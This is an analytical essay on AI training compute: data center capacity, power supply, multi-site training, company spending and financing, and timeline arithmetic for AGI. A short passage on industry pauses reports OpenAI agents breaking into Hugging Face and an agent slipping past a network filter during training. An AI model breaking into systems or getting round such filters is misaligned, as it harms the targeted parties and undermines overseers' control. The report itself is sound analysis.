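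The operating figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and cover only computing equipment, so each site's total power draw is higher. Epoch AI made the projections in June 2026.

| Site | Status | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Operating, November 2026 | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Operating, November 2026 | 946 megawatts |
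| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Operating, November 2026 | 824 megawatts |
| Goodnight (Google) | Projected for October 2027 | 2.0 million H100-equivalents |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | Projected for November 2027 | 3.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents |
| Stargate UAE (G42, for OpenAI) | Projected for January 2028 | 2.0 million H100-equivalents |
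| Wyoming (Crusoe and Tallgrass) | 1.8 gigawatts under construction in 2025 | Designed to expand to 10 gigawatts |

Epoch AI bases its projections on satellite images, permits and public disclosures. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which Cedar Rapids and Hyperion should bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. It says new sites are more likely to be late than early.

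If Meta used all of Hyperion's projected chips for one 260-day run at 40% utilization, it could train a model with about 6.6e28 FLOP by the autumn of 2028. That is 130 times Grok 4's compute and roughly matches the 4.4x annual growth between GPT-3 and Grok 4. A 2e29 FLOP run at one site would need about three times Hyperion's capacity. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3x a year, a site that size would exist around the end of 2028. At 2.3x a year, the low end of Epoch AI's test for errors in its data, it would exist by mid-2029. Either date would leave time to finish training by 2030.

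A record-setting site may not be a single training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, and the owner may use many of the chips to serve customers.

Developers announce far more data center capacity than they build. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts to be built, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure seems to leave out the power used by sites that are built but fall short of their plans, so the true share may be higher. Still, the 10 gigawatts in the Wyoming plan is only the size its developers say the site could reach.

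### Why larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within hours or days. As its needs grow, it has to order chips, then build a data center for them, and eventually pay for new power plants and chip factories.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time before use |
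|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this lead time. They think investors will scale up in steps, waiting to see what each one earns before paying for the next, so the delays add up. If OpenAI's compute, worth about $15 billion in 2025, kept growing 2.2x a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. The longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

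The size of this effect is uncertain. Near the end of the essay, Edelman and Ho put the added time at eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and say it could plausibly be four months. They also expected training runs to keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years, because companies could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

Developers have since built large data centers faster than Edelman and Ho estimated. Epoch AI (2025) reported that gigawatt-scale sites can be built in two years or less. Edelman and Ho used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a slow project, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI projected in 2026 that it will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Chip factories still take years to build, so their lead times may slow growth more than those of data centers.

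A developer that wants to finish a 260-day training run by the end of 2030 needs a working site by mid-April of that year. Construction has to start by the spring of 2028 if it takes two years, or by the spring of 2027 if it takes three. The 2027 date would come before anyone knows how valuable models trained at Hyperion's scale are.

### Grid queues and power plants

A power plant costs much less than the chips it powers. Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture and $2,500 with it, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Building and running the plant would add about 20% to hardware costs. That would rise to 40% by 2030 because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient.

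The harder problem is connecting supply and demand in time. The 2024 study reported that transmission lines typically took about ten years to build and transformers up to two years to arrive, while new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Data centers also have to wait to be connected. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts took over 55 months to process. At that rate, a developer that applied in November 2026 would get an answer in mid-2031.

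Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. xAI's Colossus and a Meta site used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid generation in their first stages. Generating gigawatts this way usually requires a large gas pipeline, and when Epoch AI published its article, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Developers tend to treat on-site generation as temporary. Colossus now runs on its own generators during peak hours and on grid electricity the rest of the time.

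Developers can build gas plants in under two years, not counting the time to get permits. The United States has expanded gas power quickly before, adding a net 250 gigawatts between 2000 and 2010, or 25 a year. Adding AI capacity at Patel's 2026 rate of 20 gigawatts a year would require nearly as fast an expansion in power supply if data centers couldn't use existing plants.

Data centers can probably use some of the grid's spare capacity, because utilities build enough for the few hours of the year when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. A training run would lose about 0.25% of its running time. Companies that serve users around the clock would have more trouble with the cuts, unless they could send the work to another region.

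The International Energy Agency (IEA) is less optimistic than most AI forecasters. In its November outlook, summarized in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centers. Their combined capacity was 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and will be about 50 gigawatts once they are complete. The IEA found that planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what local grids can support. It also expects shortages of power equipment, memory chips and advanced packaging to persist. The $4 trillion of investment it expects by 2030 has to cover equipment that includes gas turbines and transformers.

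In the IEA's main scenario, the world's data centers use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice as much as now, and AI sites account for about 75% of the increase. The AI share is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 43 gigawatts. If AI sites use 60% of their capacity on average, as data centers served by the Virginia utility Dominion do, the world would add about 70 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030.

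The IEA's scenario conflicts with the chip supply estimates in the previous section. Even the lowest estimate, in which AI uses a quarter of the world's lithography capacity in 2030, implies about 165 gigawatts of new chips from 2026 to 2030. If the IEA is right, the industry won't be able to install most of those chips on time, and the world's stock of compute will grow much less than 21-fold. The IEA's scenario looks low next to Patel's figure for 2026, which would have the United States alone complete more than a quarter of the five-year total in one year. But Patel's figure is also an expectation, and chips can be sold before there is power to run them.

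A run of 2e29 FLOP could fit within either forecast, because the 6 gigawatts it would need is about a twelfth of 70. It is less clear whether one company would control that much. OpenAI used 11 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The same share of 70 gigawatts would be 8 to 10 gigawatts, and half of that, 4 to 5 gigawatts, would be too little for the run.

### One training run across many sites

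A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run between several. Epoch AI worked out how this might be done with 10 gigawatts. Data centers would be built next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic network. They would hold 3.7 million Blackwell chips. In 100 days at 30% utilization, the chips would perform about 5e28 FLOP, or 100 times Grok 4's training compute.

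Each site would keep a full copy of the model and process part of every batch, calculating how the parameters should change to reduce errors on that part. The sites would then exchange these results, combine them and update their copies. Whether this is practical depends mainly on how long the exchange takes compared with the calculation.

Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, each of which can take at most 4.8 seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the network's fiber. Including the time to send the data, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds if each connection carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if computation stopped during each exchange, the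 run would take less than 5% longer.

| Part of the system | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber and its installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and chips, so distance is not a serious financial obstacle.

The batch size is a weaker part of the design. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, while DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If batches larger than 63 million tokens didn't work, each batch would have to finish in about 0.27 seconds. A 220-millisecond exchange after every batch could then extend the run by about 80%, unless the sites kept computing while they exchanged data. More bandwidth would help, but the equipment at the smallest site could support only a few times more.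 Newer methods reduce the data that sites have to exchange, and one from 2026, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets a run continue when some hardware fails.

Developers have already trained models across sites, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Going from two distant sites to 23 would add many points of failure, and the developer would need permits in every state the network crossed. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because sites can generate trial answers mostly independently.

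Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to link distant ones mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. A 2e29 run needs less than that and might fit within one region. Repeating the 1,600x increase would take about 19 gigawatts even with the chips expected in 2030, so it would probably require a network like this one, but with campuses of several gigawatts each instead of the sites beside gas plants.

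## Whether companies will pay for and run training at that scale

The world could have enough chips and electricity for a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 without any company carrying one out. Many companies share the chips, and each divides its own between customers, experiments and several models. The size of the largest run therefore depends on a chain of factors:

training compute = worldwide computing speed × one company's share × the run's share of that company's chips × utilization × running time

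If AI uses half of the world's lithography capacity in 2030, the middle case in the chip estimates, and compute per new gigawatt grows 1.25x a year, manufacturers will have sold about 350 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A 260-day run that finishes in 2030 has to start by mid-April, when most of those chips should be in service. A company with 12% of them, about OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, would have 42 million. If it uses a quarter of those for one run, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the run would reach 1.9e29 FLOP.

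| Company's share of the world's chips | Run's share of the company's chips | Days | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25% | 260 | 1.9e29 | 380x |
| 12% | 25% | 100 | 7.3e28 | 150x |
| 12% | 10% | 260 | 7.5e28 | 150x |
| 25% | 50% | 260 | 7.9e29 | 1,600x |

To repeat the past 1,600x increase (the last row), a company would need a quarter of the world's AI chips and would have to devote half of them to one model for almost nine months. If the International Energy Agency's electricity forecast is right, the increase in every row shrinks by more than half, because the industry couldn't install as many chips as the table assumes.

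OpenAI's past spending suggests a smaller run. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that final training runs get about a tenth of research compute. Research gets half of all compute, so final runs get about 5% of a year's total. In the example, 5% of the company's annual compute is 5e28 FLOP, only about 100 times Grok 4's total.

A company can concentrate its chips more than that. Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, said in a 2025 podcast that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held 100,000 to 200,000. But they thought developers commonly used only part of a cluster. Edelman considered three to six months a reasonable length for a run, partly because a newly trained model still needs a lot of work before release. Both expected the largest run of the decade to reach about 1e29 FLOP.

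### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus gave the clearest view of this split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's compute bill as follows. The middle two rows are the outlet's estimates.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
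| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute therefore went to training, research and internal use in 2026. The prospectus doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. For 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for running models, based on unaudited figures reported by The Information.

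Customers compete for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its customers consistently want more compute than it has.

A large training run also costs a company the sales it could have made with the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. Extra capacity would probably earn less per dollar, but the ratio shows how much revenue a company can lose by using chips for training instead. Anthropic still used most of its compute for research, presumably because it expects customers to leave if its models fall behind.

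OpenAI researchers also use coding agents, and this use, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the agents speed up research, running them may be a better use of chips than a larger final training run.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A company's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the company gets a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

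Anthropic has already expanded this way. In 2026, it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on compute in 2025. The deal raised Anthropic's compute without adding any to the world's supply.

Suppose a company starts with 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and quadruples its compute each year. The table shows its share if the world's total grows 2.5x or 2x a year.

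| End of year | World grows 2.5x a year | World grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 24% |
| 2027 | 31% | 48% |
| 2028 | 49% | 96% |
| 2029 | 79% | Impossible |

The company could grow faster than the industry for three or four years, but then there would be hardly any chips left for it to take. If two companies tried this, they would run out sooner.

For the leading developers' compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the whole industry's compute would need to grow that fast too. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, spending would have to triple annually. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of about $1 trillion in AI capital spending in 2027, so the industry would need to spend $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, about 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate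 the economy dramatically.

### What a 2e29 run would cost

At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, a 260-day run of 2e29 FLOP needs 11.1 million H100-equivalents. Providing that much compute with the chips expected in 2030 would take a site of about 4.6 gigawatts. The cost depends mainly on the price per gigawatt.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang estimated the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building shell.

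| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 4.6 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, whole site | $38 billion | $175 billion |
| Huang, computing equipment only | $33 billion to $45 billion | $150 billion to $205 billion |
| Huang, whole site | $50 billion to $60 billion | $230 billion to $280 billion |

These totals assume that a gigawatt costs the same in 2030 as in 2026. Newer chips could cost more per watt, though competition could reduce Nvidia's profit margin.

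The company would keep the site after the run. If it spreads the site's cost over five years, the length of one of Anthropic's chip leases, a 260-day run accounts for 14% of that cost, or $25 billion to $40 billion. Operating costs add about $3 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, so the run would cost roughly $28 billion to $43 billion.

That cost excludes the experiments behind the final run. If the final run again used only a tenth of the research compute, the whole program would cost ten times as much as the run itself, though a developer would probably give such an expensive run a larger share.

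### Whether anyone can afford it

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the two companies' revenue, partly from press reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

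| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports, unaudited |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Forecast in its president's testimony |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Bloomberg, probably unaudited |
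| Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of July 2026 | $65 billion | Press reports, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports, unaudited |

Anthropic's 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because US listing rules require audits only for full-year accounts. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relied on a single unnamed source, but the later quarterly figure of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, supports that run rate. OpenAI's figures are harder to check because the company has put off its own listing until 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

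Revenue figures for the two companies aren't fully comparable either, because when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share.

A 2e29 FLOP training run would cost about as much as Anthropic would spend on all its compute in a year at its late-2026 rate. Building the site would take roughly 18 to 28% of the world's current annual AI capital spending. One company couldn't easily pay for that today, but it might be able to by 2029. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. The run would then cost 27 to 42% of that annual amount.

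Anthropic blacked out the total size of its computing commitments in its public prospectus, so the full figure is not publicly known. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains why outside estimates differ. MarketWatch's $807 billion includes potential spending under deals with different terms. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, and said Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a third figure.

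Anthropic doesn't have to pay for everything up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion so that a separate company can buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without that promise and 5.75% on the largest protected part, though some of the difference reflects the order of repayment.

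Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers, with Google backing part of the rent. The organizers want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 in similar ways. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

That seems right for the next few years, but the arrangement depends on the finances of a few large suppliers. Epoch AI also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To increase spending further after that, they will have to borrow more, draw down savings or earn more. A site for an 8e29 run would cost about $700 billion to $1.1 trillion, so lenders would have to trust one developer with nearly as much as the whole industry now invests in a year.

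### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov thinks spending on this scale will stop rising unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Abilene in 2026. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast, or growth of 3.55x a year.

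Better price-performance accounts for only about 1.4x of that, and most of the rest comes from spending. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated the cost of Abilene's at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of 2.35x a year. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure very unlikely without much more capable AI.

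If spending levels off in 2028, growth falls to 1.4x a year. Growth of 3.55x a year multiplies compute by about 2,000 in the six years from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4x, another 2,000x takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

so the industry would finish repeating the increase around 2050.

Nesov's argument is about the size of the largest training system. Worldwide compute could keep growing faster than 1.4x for a while with flat spending, because companies would add new chips while many older ones still worked. His forecast also allows a 2e29 FLOP run, since his $140 billion system would do about 2.7e29 FLOP in 260 days at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, so the slowdown would mainly affect larger runs.

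Rising revenue is a good reason to expect spending to keep growing past 2028. In a reply to a commenter, Nesov guessed that a winning AI company might earn about $100 billion a year if models didn't get much better. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. You and Bye argue that if combined revenue exceeds $300 billion within another year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its abilities then stop improving. An industry that size could probably support larger systems than the ones Nesov describes.

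But revenue can't keep tripling for long. By You and Bye's calculation, six more years at that rate would make it as large as today's world economy. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third, which is still a rate of more than 4x a year.

Another commenter argued that Nesov gave too little weight to chip production. The commenter estimated that AI used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so factories could switch more of it to AI. Even after AI had used up this spare capacity, the commenter predicted, output would grow 1.3x a year and efficiency 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate after allowing for slow growth in company spending, and moved the date for the second 2,000x from 2050 to 2045. Lower chip prices would help only once, and he estimated that removing chipmakers' entire profit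 margin would save less than three of the 22 years.

A third commenter worried that the slowdown could be worse, because chip designers may need ever-larger research budgets to keep improving price-performance, and those budgets might stop growing if chip sales do. Nesov agreed that price-performance could stall but saw no clear evidence that it depends so directly on spending.

Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. The lithography estimates imply that worldwide compute will grow only 1.8x to 2.5x a year to 2030. More revenue could help a company outbid others for chips, but it couldn't get many new factories built in time.

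### Pauses and calls to slow down

Companies can also decide not to train. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28.

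A second pause was broader. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent had slipped past a network filter during training on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It planned to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed length.

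Anthropic's restrictions were narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

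These pauses delayed training but probably didn't reduce the maximum size of later runs. If compute grows 4x a year, it grows about 5% in two weeks. Even after a longer pause, a developer could resume training with all the chips that had arrived in the meantime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general call and promised to match that commitment. Neither promise limits how much compute a company may use. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow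 down unless the rest of the industry does.

*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected restrictions on AI. On September 29, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which sets no known limit on training compute. A later government could impose a limit, and the supply of chips would then no longer determine the size of the largest training run.

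None of the companies is known to have cancelled or shrunk a data center because of these pauses. Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its plans for hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, including its own data centers. It has to pay for most of that capacity whether or not it trains models on it. A long pause would be expensive, but Anthropic could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips to serve customers.

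## How errors in the inputs move the date

If AGI needs *R* times as much training compute as the largest run so far, and training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to get there is

years = ln *R* / ln *g*

The table applies this to another 1,600-fold increase, the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It counts from mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

| Growth per year | Years to 1,600x | Date | Before the end of 2030? | Shift if *R* is off by 10x |
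|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4.6 | Early 2030 | Yes | 1.4 years |
| 4x | 5.3 | Autumn 2030 | Yes | 1.7 years |
| 2.5x | 8.1 | Mid-2033 | No | 2.5 years |
| 1.4x | 22 | Mid-2047 | No | 6.8 years |

Training compute has to grow by an average of at least 3.8x a year to complete the 1,600x increase before the end of 2030. At 4x, a developer would finish about two months before the deadline, with little time left to test and release the model. Sevilla and Edelman argued in 2025 that growth would fall to between 2.5x and 3x a year once training runs stopped getting longer. At 3x, the developer would finish in early 2032. Their guess of 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade implies growth of 2.6x a year from Grok 4, which would move the date to early 2033.

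The shift in the last column is ln 10 / ln *g*. It depends only on the growth rate, so a tenfold error moves the date by the same amount whether AGI needs 100 times Grok 4's compute or a million times. A tenfold error is modest, since estimates of the requirement differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Why the late dates spread out

The growth rate probably won't stay constant. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.4x a year after that, the rate Nesov expects if spending stops rising. It would have grown 128-fold by the end of 2028.

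| Compute needed, relative to Grok 4 | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 16x | Mid-2027 |
| 160x | August 2029 |
| 1,600x | Mid-2036 |
| 16,000x | Spring 2043 |

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 160x, and they think the true figure is as likely to be ten times lower as ten times higher. AGI comes about two years earlier than expected if the figure is lower, and about seven years later if it's higher. The uncertainty about the date is therefore skewed toward later dates, even though the uncertainty about compute is symmetric.

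80,000 Hours describes a similar slowdown. It thinks world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029, even if ASML built lithography machines as fast as it could. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5x a year, and a tenfold error would add 5.7 years. Software progress would probably slow as well, because researchers would have less additional compute for experiments and the pool of new researchers would run low. Progress that used to take two years could then take five to seven. 80,000 Hours concludes that if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, the chance of reaching that point in any given year falls.

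Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In August 2025, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, was July 2032. The middle half of the answers ran from November 2027 to December 2041, or from 4.6 years before the median to 9.4 years after it. The AI Futures Project, which builds a detailed model of AI progress, explained the shape the same way in a reply to a reader, saying that growth in compute and human labor slows in the later years of its model. It added that evidence for later dates might make it less confident, because its forecast would then be spread over more years.

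### Combining three uncertain inputs

Software progress can be added to the formula. If *R* is now a requirement in effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, then

years = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

Small errors in these rates compound. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms to get 11.25x, which they round down to 10x. Over five years, 11.25x a year compounds to about 180,000x. If each of the three rates were a fifth lower, the total would be only 6,300x, and if each were a fifth higher, it would be 2,800,000x. Reaching 180,000x would take 6.9 years at the lower rates and 4.1 years at the higher ones.

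A fuller example lets the requirement, software and supply each take one of three values. All the values are illustrative:

- AGI needs 4,000, 400,000 or 40 million times Grok 4's effective compute. The middle value is about as much as effective compute grew in the past five years if algorithms improved 3x a year.
- Algorithms improve 1.5x, 3x or 6x a year.
- Physical training compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028, and then 4x, 2x or 1.4x a year.

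| Effective compute needed | Software gain per year | 4x after 2028 | 2x after 2028 | 1.4x after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000x | 6x | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 4,000x | 3x | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 4,000x | 1.5x | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 400,000x | 6x | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 400,000x | 3x | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 400,000x | 1.5x | 2032 | 2035 | 2037 |
| 40 million x | 6x | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
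| 40 million x | 3x | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 40 million x | 1.5x | 2035 | 2039 | 2044 |

AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 12 of the 27 combinations, and a few days later in one more. If all 27 are equally likely, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 44%, and the median date is spring 2031. The earliest date is about three years before the median, and the latest is about 13 years after it.

With the other two inputs at their middle values, varying the software rate moves the date by more than five years, and varying the requirement moves it by about five. Varying the growth in supply after 2028 moves it by slightly more than one year, partly because the example assumes fast growth until then. Supply growth matters much more when the other inputs are unfavorable. In the bottom row, slower growth delays AGI from 2035 to 2044.

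Treating the combinations as equally likely assumes that the inputs are independent, which they aren't. Revenue from useful AI pays for chips, researchers use the chips for experiments that improve algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more useful. The compute requirement is probably linked to the other two inputs as well, because if AGI needs relatively little compute, today's systems are already close to it and should be earning more. 80,000 Hours estimates that another 100-fold scale-up beyond the clusters planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford only if AI revenue also reached trillions.

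A simple way to account for the link between software and supply is to allow only matching pairs: 6x software with 4x supply growth after 2028, 3x with 2x, and 1.5x with 1.4x. That leaves nine dates. Their median is still spring 2031, but the share after 2035 doubles, from 3 in 27 to 2 in 9. If the requirement also has to match, only three dates remain: 2028, 2031 and 2044. The real links are weaker than this, and some work in the opposite direction. For example, very capable AI might lead companies or governments to pause training.

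Ignoring these links can produce misleadingly small probabilities. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. A commenter asked what one 60% estimate referred to and why the essay multiplied it by ten other factors. Eleven independent steps with a 60% chance each would all succeed only 0.4% of the time. If all eleven depended on the same underlying cause, the chance could be as high as 60%. Multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but that assumption is hard to keep in mind through eleven estimates.

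### METR's time horizons

Knowing when the industry will reach a level of compute isn't enough to predict what AI will be able to do at that point. METR's time horizon is one attempt to measure ability in units that a forecaster can extrapolate. METR times skilled people on software tasks of different lengths, tests how often a model completes each task, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

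| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The figures through GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the series isn't fully consistent. In the January data, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

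METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to observe the model failing enough tasks. The best models now complete most of the long tasks in the set, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the shape of the curve METR fits to them. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to design them and pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

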